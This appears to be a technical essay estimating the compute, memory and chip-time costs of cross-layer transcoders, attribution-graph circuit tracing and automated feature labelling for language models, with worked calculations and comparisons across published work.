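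Both estimates assume that a single run succeeds. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, an activation function whose sparsity depends on a penalty, and nobody can predict the final number of active features from the penalty alone. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Cross-Layer TopK* that hitting a target therefore takes repeated runs, which use substantial compute for a large CLT. They tried a version of the penalty that aims at a set number of active features on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base. The run stalled at 452 active features per token, above its target, and 41% of the features were dead, meaning they hadn't fired in the last 8.2 million tokens. In dense training, a dead feature uses as much compute as a live one. Zhuo and colleagues' own method fixes the sparsity in advance by keeping the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers, and it left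 3% dead. A laboratory that trained five CLTs at different penalties, to match the number of sparsity levels in Gemma Scope, would use 8% or 9% as much compute as it took to train either Gemma model.

Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling the features nearly quadruples the FLOP. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens. Multiplying features by tokens gives a figure 32 times that of the Gemma 2 9B example. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's depth or vector length, but if they matched Gemma 2 9B's, the run would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 120,000 H100-hours, or 70% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

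### Are they worth more than per-layer transcoders?

The compute used to train the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on Gemma 2 9B could instead train per-layer transcoders with 11 times as many features, about 56 million. The CLT is the better use of that compute only if each of its features is as useful as about 11 per-layer features.

The early evidence was mixed. In their 2024 note, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues compared per-layer SAEs with crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary whose features span several layers, on an 18-layer model. Crosscoders that read from and wrote to every layer needed about twice as many FLOP as the SAEs to reach the same loss. A variant whose features read and write in the same pattern as a CLT's did slightly worse than the SAEs. However, this loss penalises a feature separately for every layer it writes to. When they counted each active feature once for the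 whole model, crosscoders did far better than the SAEs. To save compute, they also restricted each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but a restricted crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that used the same compute.

Ameisen and colleagues found that, at a fixed training cost, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) beat per-layer transcoders on some metrics and were comparable on others, even with dense arithmetic. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features for the same performance. A concept that persists through the model has to appear again in each per-layer transcoder. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, the per-layer graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT replaced with features at layer 1. With 10 million features for each method, the average path from input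 to output was 2.3 steps long for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may actually take some of the steps that the CLT leaves out.

In their 2025 overview, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with CLTs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave the per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs 32,768, and trained both on 100 million tokens. By the formulas above, the per-layer transcoders had 2.4 billion parameters and the CLTs 2.3 billion, so training took about the same number of FLOP for each. At the sparsity levels useful for circuit tracing, the CLTs generally accounted for more of the model's computation, but not dramatically more. A group with limited engineering time may therefore have good reason to choose per-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that other groups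 might find them easier or more cost-effective.

### Memory and network traffic

A CLT can be much harder to train than per-layer transcoders even when both take the same FLOP. A team can train per-layer transcoders a few layers at a time on whatever chips it has, but all the layers of a CLT have to train together, and they are too large for one chip. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that the parameters can stay at 16-bit precision, but that Adam, the standard training algorithm, needs its running averages at 32-bit precision. Adam normally keeps two of these for each parameter, so each parameter takes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 bytes. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B would then need 668 gigabytes, or nine H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and the one for Gemma 2 9B would need 4 terabytes, or 51 H100s. These figures don't include memory for activations.

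Splitting a CLT across chips creates a lot of network traffic. Ameisen and colleagues give each chip a portion of the features. For every batch, each chip computes its features' contribution to the predicted MLP outputs, and the chips sum these contributions over the network. Each chip does the same amount of arithmetic as it would for a per-layer transcoder, but the CLT needs L times as much network bandwidth because it predicts a vector per token for each of the L layers instead of just one.

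For Gemma 2 9B, with a batch of 4,096 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the prediction for one layer takes 4,096 × 3,584 × 2 bytes = 29 megabytes. The predictions for all 42 layers take 1.2 gigabytes, and the chips have to combine that much data at every training step. The fast links inside one machine can handle this. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that once a CLT outgrows a single eight-GPU machine, the slow links between machines can severely degrade training. By the memory estimate above, Anthropic's example CLT for Gemma 2 2B is already too large for one such machine.

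Chips can send less data if each one holds the decoder weights for a slice of every output vector, instead of for a portion of the features. Each chip then needs to receive only the active features' identities and strengths, typically a few hundred values per token, compared with 150,528 for a full set of predictions on Gemma 2 9B. Ameisen and colleagues proposed this arrangement but hadn't built it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses it in its open training code. In a test on four GPUs in one machine, the code reached 48% of the theoretical speed with this arrangement, compared with 40% when it split the work by feature.

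Any method that covers every layer needs a lot of disk space. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the activations for 1 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up more than 130 terabytes. That total comes from storing an input and an output vector for each token at each of 16 layers, with 2,048 numbers per vector and 2 bytes per number.

### Skipping the zeros

Sparse kernels save more compute on a CLT than on other dictionaries because a larger share of a CLT's arithmetic is in its decoders. The encoder must still run in full on the forward pass to determine which features are active.

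If the decoder's arithmetic becomes negligible and the encoder stays dense, training takes about 6 × N × n FLOP per token. This is lower by a factor of (L + 3) ÷ 2, in line with the "up to n_layers/2" that Ameisen and colleagues cite. The Gemma 2 9B run would fall from about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to 3.2 × 10²⁰, or 0.08% of the model's training compute. The same change would only halve the compute for per-layer transcoders, so training a CLT feature would then take about as many FLOP as training a per-layer one. Ameisen and colleagues hadn't implemented sparse kernels when they published their estimates. JumpReLU's training signal also reaches inactive features, and they hadn't tested whether ignoring those features would do any harm.

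Google DeepMind used sparse kernels for the multi-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues report that these kernels reduced the growth in FLOPs from quadratic to roughly linear in the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows quadratically, so they had to spread the decoder weights over many devices.

McDougall and colleagues also saved compute by building each CLT from trained single-layer dictionaries and then training it further. Single-layer dictionaries train faster and are easier to run in parallel. Joining them directly produced many near-copies of the same feature at different layers, so the researchers selected features from the earliest layer upwards and, after each selection, excluded the most similar features in later layers. The assembled CLT started with many more active features than they wanted, so they gradually lowered the target number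 over 50,000 steps.

Even so, they describe multi-layer dictionaries as needing much greater computing resources to train than single-layer ones, and they trained CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. For the three larger models, they trained crosscoders covering four layers each. The number of parameters may explain this choice. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, and its widest CLT has about 524,000 features. If that is the total for all layers, the CLT has 8.8 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. A CLT with the same number of features per layer, relative to vector length, would need 5.8 million features and about 1.0 trillion parameters. At 10 bytes each, those parameters would fill the memory of nearly 130 H100s, and sparse kernels would not reduce the memory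 needed.

Sparse kernels also reduce training time by less than they reduce arithmetic. On Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, skipping the decoder's zeros should cut the FLOP by a factor of up to 19.5, but Zhuo and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.9 times per training step. The rest of the step, including the dense encoder and the network traffic, doesn't shrink by nearly as much, and the sparse operations take a long time for the little arithmetic they do.

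Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues timed several kernels on a batch of about a million tokens, with 128 of 524,288 features active per token. The fastest took 0.84 seconds for a forward pass through a decoder with vectors of 2,048 numbers. That pass needs 2 × 1,048,576 × 128 × 2,048 = 5.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the chip performed about 0.65 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 500 trillion for the H100 in Anthropic's estimates. A sparse kernel spends nearly all its time fetching decoder vectors from memory, whereas a dense multiplication fetches each vector once and uses it for many tokens. FLOP are therefore a poor guide to training time when the kernel skips inactive features.

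### Chip-hours paid

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, report both the size of their CLTs and the time they took, which makes it possible to compare the formula with a real bill. They trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, using 307 million tokens. It took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s, or 141 H100-hours. The formula gives:

- Parameters: 16 × 65,536 × 2,048 × 9.5 = 20.4 billion
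- FLOP: 6 × 20.4 × 10⁹ × 307 × 10⁶ = 3.8 × 10¹⁹
- Time at half of peak speed: 21 H100-hours

The real run took 6.7 times as long. Draye and colleagues' parameter formula leaves out the decoder from each layer to itself. Using it would lower the FLOP by about a tenth and widen the gap between the calculated and actual times. The table compares this run with the other CLTs for which there is enough information. The columns for parameters, FLOP and formula hours are calculations that assume dense arithmetic throughout.

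| CLT | Total features | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours by formula | H100-hours reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Goodfire | 590,000 | 3.4 billion | 100 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 | — |
| GPT-2, Draye and colleagues | 295,000 | 1.7 billion | 209 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | 41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues | 1.05 million | 20.4 billion | 307 million | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 21 | 141 |
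| Gemma 2 2B, Ameisen and colleagues | 2 million | 67 billion | 1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 220 | 210 (estimate) |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues | 5 million | 403 billion | 3 billion | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 4,000 | 3,844 (estimate) |

The first row comes from Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which doesn't report hardware time. The last two rows are budgets for hypothetical runs. Open CLTs have been smaller. For example, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists one for Gemma 2 2B with about 426,000 features, roughly a fifth of the number in Anthropic's example.

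The GPT-2 run in the second row took 34 times as long as the formula predicts. Part of the gap comes from its 32-bit precision, at which an H100 is much slower, but the Llama run used 16-bit numbers and still took longer than predicted. Running the subject model doesn't explain the gap, since a forward pass through Llama-3.2-1B for every token would take well under one H100-hour. Slow links between machines can't be the cause either, because all eight chips were in one machine. Draye and colleagues don't break the time down further.

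The gap may be even wider, because their software switches to a sparse decoder when that becomes faster, which for a CLT of this width happens at about 100 active features per token. The Llama run dropped below that level a third of the way through. If the switch was on, the chips did only about 8 H100-hours' worth of arithmetic in 141 H100-hours. The routine that CLT-Forge uses for sparse decoding took 1.87 seconds in Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues' benchmark, more than twice as long as the fastest routine.

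A CLT's share of training compute depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip time. Llama-3.2-1B took an estimated 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, and its CLT took 0.07% as many. If Meta's chips ran at half of peak speed during training, the CLT took about 0.5% as many H100-hours as the model. At the efficiency of the Llama CLT run, Anthropic's figure of 3,844 H100-hours for a Gemma 2 9B CLT would rise to about 26,000. A laboratory with better-tuned software should need far fewer, though a CLT of that size would also have to be spread over at least seven machines.

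## What does it cost to trace one prompt?

A laboratory trains its transcoders once, but it needs a new attribution graph for each output token it wants to explain. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave a small research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and traced why the model continued with "DAG". Their graph connects features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the matching letters, which in turn connect to the output.

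### Building the graph

The method has seven steps:

1. Run the prompt through the subject model and save its activations. Also save the attention patterns, which set how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and the normalisation denominators, which are the numbers the model divides its vectors by to keep them at a steady scale.
2. Run the transcoders on the saved activations and list every active feature with its layer and token position. Record whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct as error nodes.
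3. Freeze the attention patterns and denominators at their saved values, and hold the MLP outputs constant. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. Pick a target node, which is either an active feature or a candidate output token, and start a backward pass from the point where it reads the residual stream.
5. The pass gives the target's sensitivity to the residual stream at every earlier layer and position. Combine this with the decoder vectors of the earlier features to get the strength of every edge into the target, and enter the results as one row of a matrix.
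6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other target.
7. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The strength of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes for each unit of that activation. With a CLT, w(s→t) adds up what the source writes at every layer before the target's.

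Ameisen and colleagues report that the compute needed to trace a prompt grows linearly with the number of active features, and that most of it goes to backward passes through the subject model. A single backward pass can estimate how much every feature affects the output. Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) used this to estimate the effect of swapping any internal activation between two prompts, with two forward passes and one backward pass. An attribution graph also shows what activated each feature, so it needs many more backward passes, one for each active feature.

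### Why the cost grows with the square of prompt length

Tracing needs only half the arithmetic of a training backward pass, because the model's parameters don't change. One pass therefore takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the same as a forward pass, and a full graph takes

active features × 2 × parameters × prompt tokens

The number of active features also depends on the length of the prompt. If L0 counts the features active on a token across all layers, there are L0 × prompt tokens of them, so

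graph ≈ 2 × L0 × parameters × (prompt tokens)²

At a fixed L0, doubling the length of the prompt quadruples the cost. Consider a 50-token prompt with 200 active features per token, in a model with 100 billion active parameters:

- Active features: 50 × 200 = 10,000
- One pass: 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP
- Full graph: 10,000 × 10¹³ = 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is about 200 seconds on one H100 at half of peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a plausible size for a frontier model, uses as much compute as producing a billion such graphs.

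This estimate is high. Because the MLP outputs are constants, the signal skips the MLPs and passes only through the value and output matrices of the attention layers, which hold about a sixth of the parameters in the standard transformer design. A pass that starts halfway up the model also covers only half the layers. Software that fully exploited both facts could need about a twelfth of the arithmetic. The calculations below use the simpler formula.

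The result also depends on what L0 counts. Ameisen and colleagues count active features across the whole CLT rather than in one layer. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer research model had an L0 of 88, and their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235. The 200 in the example is therefore realistic for a CLT, but it would be far too low for most sets of per-layer transcoders, whose developers usually report L0 for each layer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, allowed 48 active features in each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, or up to 1,632 per token. For the 62-layer Gemma 3 model, Gemma Scope 2's target of 100 per layer comes to 6,200 per token. A full graph built from those transcoders would take about 31 times as many backward passes as one with 200 features per token. CLTs take more compute to train, but they can greatly reduce the compute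 needed for each graph.

The table applies the formula to longer prompts, with 200 active features per token and 100 billion active parameters. The last column is for a graph built with backward passes from only the 7,500 most influential features.

| Prompt tokens | Active features | FLOP, full graph | H100-hours, full graph | Full graphs per 10²⁶ FLOP | Edge matrix | FLOP, capped graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
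| 50 | 10,000 | 10¹⁷ | 0.06 | 1 billion | 400 megabytes | 7.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 22 | 2.5 million | 160 gigabytes | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10,000 | 2 million | 4 × 10²¹ | 2,200 | 25,000 | 16 terabytes | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100,000 | 20 million | 4 × 10²³ | 220,000 | 250 | 1.6 petabytes | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

The figures in the last row are somewhat low because the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the arithmetic for attention between tokens, which is no longer small at that length.

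### Memory and pruning

The edge matrix has a row and a column for every active feature, so its size also grows with the square of prompt length. The table assumes 4 bytes per entry and leaves out the error nodes. About three-quarters of the entries are always zero, because edges run only from earlier layers to later ones and never from later tokens to earlier ones. An ordinary matrix still stores those zeros. At 1,000 tokens, the matrix needs the memory of two H100s.

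Pruning makes the graph small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, they compute

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Each power of A covers paths of one length, so an entry of B adds up the strengths of all the paths between two nodes, however many steps they take. The researchers rank the nodes by their total influence on the output, keep the top ones that together account for 80% of it, and then keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

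This pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. A graph with 10,000 features and about 25 million possible edges would shrink to roughly 1,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. On another acronym prompt, lowering the threshold from 95% to the default 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

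Pruning takes little arithmetic. Inverting a matrix with 10,000 rows takes about 2 × 10¹² FLOP, or 0.002% of the compute used for the graph in the example. But pruning doesn't save any backward passes, because the ranking uses edges that the software has already computed.

### Tracing only the influential features

For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe an adaptive method that avoids computing most of the graph. It starts from the output tokens and finds the features that feed them. It then estimates which of those features most influence the output, runs backward passes from the top few, and updates the estimates with the new edges. It treats features it hasn't reached yet as errors, and stops after a set number of features.

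With that number fixed, the cost is

features traced × 2 × parameters × prompt tokens

and grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt. PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the download page for an open-source tracing library, lists a default limit of 7,500 features. At that limit, a graph for a 1,000-token prompt takes 27 times less compute than the full graph in the table, and one for a 10,000-token prompt takes 267 times less.

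Because of the limit, the software also traces a smaller share of the active features as prompts get longer. At 10,000 tokens, 7,500 features are 0.4% of those active. Ameisen and colleagues found that a small part of the graph typically contains most of the important paths, but they evaluated their graphs on short passages. A long argument may depend on many weak contributions spread over thousands of tokens, and a capped graph could miss many of them.

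Researchers limit the number of features in a graph even for small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also stops at 7,500 features, on the grounds that the rest are unlikely to matter and that larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether code written by Gemma 2 2B is correct, sets the limit at 8,192 and skips prompts longer than 550 characters (roughly 140 tokens).

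### Measured run times

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library in May 2025, along with a version that runs on the Neuronpedia website. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Google's free Colab service provides the smaller amount. A model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, which keeps total memory use close to that of the model alone.

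The 2025 paper covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the library was designed for subject models that fit on a single GPU. PyPI now lists transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so tracing it would require splitting it across at least three H100s.

Hanna and colleagues give no run times, but Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that Neuronpedia produces a graph for Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds. This fits the formula. For a 20-token prompt and the full 7,500 features, the cost is

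7,500 × 2 × 2.0 × 10⁹ × 20 = 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

or about 1.2 seconds on an H100 at half of peak speed. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs two weeks after the launch. If these were typical prompts, all of them together took less than two H100-hours of arithmetic.

Longer inputs have taken far more time than the formula predicts. Yang and colleagues extended the library to handle images and traced Gemma 3 4B as it answered simple questions about them. The model turns each image into 256 tokens, which can have up to 418,000 active features in total, at 48 per token in each layer. They limited the graph to 7,500 features, but tracing still took 20 minutes on one H100. The formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for about 270 tokens, or 32 seconds, so the measured time was about 37 times as long. The edge matrix may be part of the reason. If the cap applies only to targets and every active feature remains a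 possible source, the matrix has 7,500 rows and more than 400,000 columns, and takes up about 12 gigabytes at 4 bytes per entry. Reading decoders from disk would slow the work further.

Yang and colleagues then spent another 20 H100-hours finding the images and texts that activate the roughly 1,000 features in one graph, 60 times the chip time needed to compute the graph itself. Tools for text models usually do this once, in advance, for every feature in the dictionary. Yang and colleagues did it only for the features that appeared in a graph, which saved storage but meant doing it again for each new graph. Training the transcoders had taken about 60 hours on eight H100s, as much chip time as computing 1,440 graphs or analysing the features of 24.

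In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the fastest published tracing rate. They traced Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 arithmetic prompts in about six hours on four H100s, an average of about 8.6 seconds of GPU time per graph. Their graphs use the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. One backward pass from the output scores all the neurons, and the software computes edges only for those above a threshold, by default 0.5% of the output score. They also processed several prompts at once on each GPU and removed needless waiting between steps. Their software can split a model across GPUs, and they used it on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

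Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts, and say they used so few because generating graphs takes a lot of compute. By the formula, 260 graphs like the one in the 50-token example would take 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 14 H100-hours, which is very little for a frontier laboratory. But the team compared CLTs of several sizes with per-layer transcoders and with raw neurons, so each prompt needed many graphs. Their software may also have run well below the speed the formula assumes, as Yang and colleagues' did.

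### Checking a graph by intervention

A graph describes the frozen stand-in for the model, and the model itself may work differently. Researchers therefore test a graph by changing some features' activations, rerunning the model, and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Each test takes at most one forward pass.

A few targeted tests add very little compute. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of related features at once and try ending the change at several different layers. Testing ten groups with 20 end layers each would take 200 forward passes, or 2% of the compute for the 10,000-feature graph.

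Testing every feature in a graph takes about as much compute as building the graph, because each feature needs its own forward pass. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 20 prompts and found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off. They used a fixed range of layers for that experiment. In a related experiment that measured effects on the output, they repeated the test over different ranges, and each extra range adds another forward pass per feature. A laboratory that wants to check every graph this thoroughly should expect to at least double its compute per prompt.

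### Attention

All the compute costs so far are for graphs that take the attention patterns as given. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the likely mechanism, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this limitation makes the graph essentially useless, although producing it takes just as much compute.

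Explaining attention requires a different kind of edge. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the product of a feature at one position and a feature at the other, so each contribution comes from a pair of features. If 100 features matter at each position, each attention head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 token pairs, counting each token with itself, so each head has about 13 million contributions. A model with 1,000 heads has about 13 billion, compared with about 25 million possible edges in the ordinary graph.

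Each contribution takes little compute, so storing and sorting the contributions would probably be harder than calculating them. A researcher could reduce their number by examining only the heads and token pairs that carry strong edges in the ordinary graph. Hanna and colleagues note that later work addresses the problem with dictionaries trained on attention layers or the residual stream, and they say their library does not yet support tracing from attention patterns.

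### Reasoning transcripts

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. For a 10,000-token transcript and the same 100-billion-parameter model, the full graph takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 2,200 H100-hours. Writing the transcript took 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The graph takes 2 million times as much compute because it needs a pass over the whole text for each of the 2 million active features.

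Explaining every token in the transcript would take only slightly more compute than explaining the last one. The full graph already contains the edges into every feature at every position, so the other tokens need only their own output nodes. At ten candidate outputs per token, that adds 100,000 passes to the 2 million, or 5%. A capped graph takes much less compute for a single token, but computing one separately for each of the 10,000 tokens would take 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, about 18 times as much as the full graph with all its outputs, because many of the graphs would trace the same features again. However, the full graph's edge matrix would fill the memory of 200 H100s.

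Published work on reasoning has avoided these costs by tracing less:

- *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each reasoning step, following only the strongest connections backwards from the output.
- *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a compact graph for each sentence.
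- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces a single token, the word "Wait" at a point where a model reconsiders its solution to a maths problem.

If the 10,000-token transcript has 100 steps, one capped graph per step would take 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 420 H100-hours. That is a hundredth of the compute needed for a capped graph of every token, but still a lot for one answer.

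*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also reduces the number of active features. Its transcoders capture only what changed when a base model became a reasoning model, and they have an L0 of 1.4. A 10,000-token transcript therefore has 14,000 active features if L0 is measured across the whole model, or 14,000 per layer if it is measured for a single layer. Either way, the count is far below the 2 million calculated above. But the graph doesn't explain the base model's computation, and some of the features behind "Wait" draw mainly on that computation.

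### A sample of daily traffic

Running a model over a text takes one forward pass. Tracing one of the text's tokens with a capped graph takes up to 7,500 passes, each using about as much compute as that forward pass. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the text. A laboratory that wanted to keep tracing below 1% of the compute it devotes to serving users could therefore trace one token in about one of every 750,000 exchanges.

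Suppose a service handles a billion exchanges a day, each 1,000 tokens long, with the same 100-billion-parameter model. Serving them takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per capped graph, tracing one token per sampled exchange would take:

| Share of exchanges traced | Graphs per day | FLOP per day | Compared with serving | Compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 0.75% | 0.0015% |
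| One in a thousand | 1 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 times | 1.5% |
| All | 1 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 7,500 times | 15 times |

Tracing the smallest sample would need about 35 H100s running around the clock at half of peak speed, or about 1,300 if the software fell as far short of that speed as Yang and colleagues' did. A large laboratory could afford either, but it would also need some way to read 1,000 graphs a day.

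## What does it cost to label features and read graphs?

Before anyone can read an attribution graph, someone has to label its features. A lab can label the whole dictionary in advance or only the features that appear in its graphs. Someone must then work out what each graph shows.

### How automated labelling works

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe an open-source pipeline with three steps:

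1. Run the subject model over a sample of text and save passages on which each feature fires.
2. Show a language model some of those passages, with the activating tokens marked, and ask it for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a scorer model and measure how well it predicts where the feature fires in other passages.

They sampled 10 million tokens of text and showed Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature.

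The first step takes little compute. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a CLT with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Running the encoders of a CLT that size, along with a subject model that has the dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a little over one H100-hour. But a sample that small misses rare features. About 15% of the features in a 131K-wide dictionary for Gemma 2 9B never fired in Paulo and colleagues' sample, partly because its passages were shorter than the ones used in training.

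The other two steps are ordinary use of a language model, so their compute is

labelling ≈ features × tokens per feature × 2 × the labelling model's parameters

For 30 million features, 5,000 tokens per feature and a labelling model with 70 billion parameters:

- Tokens: 30 × 10⁶ × 5,000 = 1.5 × 10¹¹
- FLOP per token: 2 × 70 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹¹
- Total: 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, or about 12,000 H100-hours

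Training such a CLT with dense arithmetic would take about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so labelling would add about 10%. With ideal sparse kernels, training would take only about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, and labelling would take twice as much compute as training.

Labelling can also take more compute than training for ordinary SAEs. Each label in this example takes 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about twice the 12 × 3,584 × 8 × 10⁹ = 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP it takes to train one feature of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary on 8 billion tokens. Labelling takes relatively less compute for larger subject models, because training a feature takes more when the model's vectors are longer or the dictionary is trained on more text, while labelling it takes the same amount. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 for 40 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published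 GPT-4's vector length, but if it matched GPT-3's 12,288, training took about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, and labelling every feature would add 12%.

### Why scoring costs more than explaining

The 5,000 tokens in the example cover one explanation and a light test on about 20 passages. More thorough scoring takes far more tokens, because the explainer reads one set of passages once, while the scorer must check the explanation against many new passages, including ones on which the feature does not activate.

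Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of scoring feature explanations. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and picks out the ones that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. In simulation, the older method, it predicts the feature's activation on every token. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage.

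The table uses their token counts and prices, with 100 passages per feature for scoring. The FLOP and H100-hours are calculations for 30 million features. The model has 70 billion parameters in every row except the last, where it has 400 million.

| Step | Tokens per feature | FLOP | H100-hours | Price per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (passages only) | 1,280 | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 3,000 | $200 |
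| Detection | 17,200 | 7.2 × 10²² | 40,000 | $5,900 |
| Fuzzing | 19,800 | 8.3 × 10²² | 46,000 | $6,800 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | 4.4 × 10²³ | 245,000 | $36,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 543,600 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 million | $187,000 |
| Embedding | 4,000 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | 53 | $500 |

The $200 figure looks low. The scoring prices imply about $0.34 per million tokens, and at that rate the 40 passages alone would cost $435 per million features. Even so, explaining costs much less than scoring by any method that uses the 70-billion-parameter model. Detection and fuzzing together would take about 70% as much compute as training the CLT. A server can avoid much of this compute by caching the instructions and worked examples, which repeat from one request to the next and make up about 70% of the tokens.

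Even these tests measure precision poorly. Precision is the share of passages matching an explanation that activate the feature. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" covers every case, so it has perfect recall, and it scored highly in earlier work. But it also matches many passages where the feature doesn't fire. They called precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" with GPT-4 as the simulator.

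According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature fires on less than 0.01% of passages. Suppose an explanation matches one random passage in 10,000, and a researcher wants 20 matches to check. The scorer would have to process about 200,000 passages of 32 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens, for each feature. Doing this for 30 million features with a 70-billion-parameter scorer would take roughly 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a quarter of the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

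Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. Gao and colleagues replaced English explanations with short token patterns containing wildcards. A program can check these patterns without a large language model, but they can't express most ideas. EleutherAI proposed taking test passages from features with similar decoder vectors, because these passages are more likely to expose an explanation that is too broad.

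A score that takes little compute can also be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The pipeline had cropped most of the activating passages so that the feature's strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached 97.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanation. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, but a rule that only counted the marks did nearly as well.

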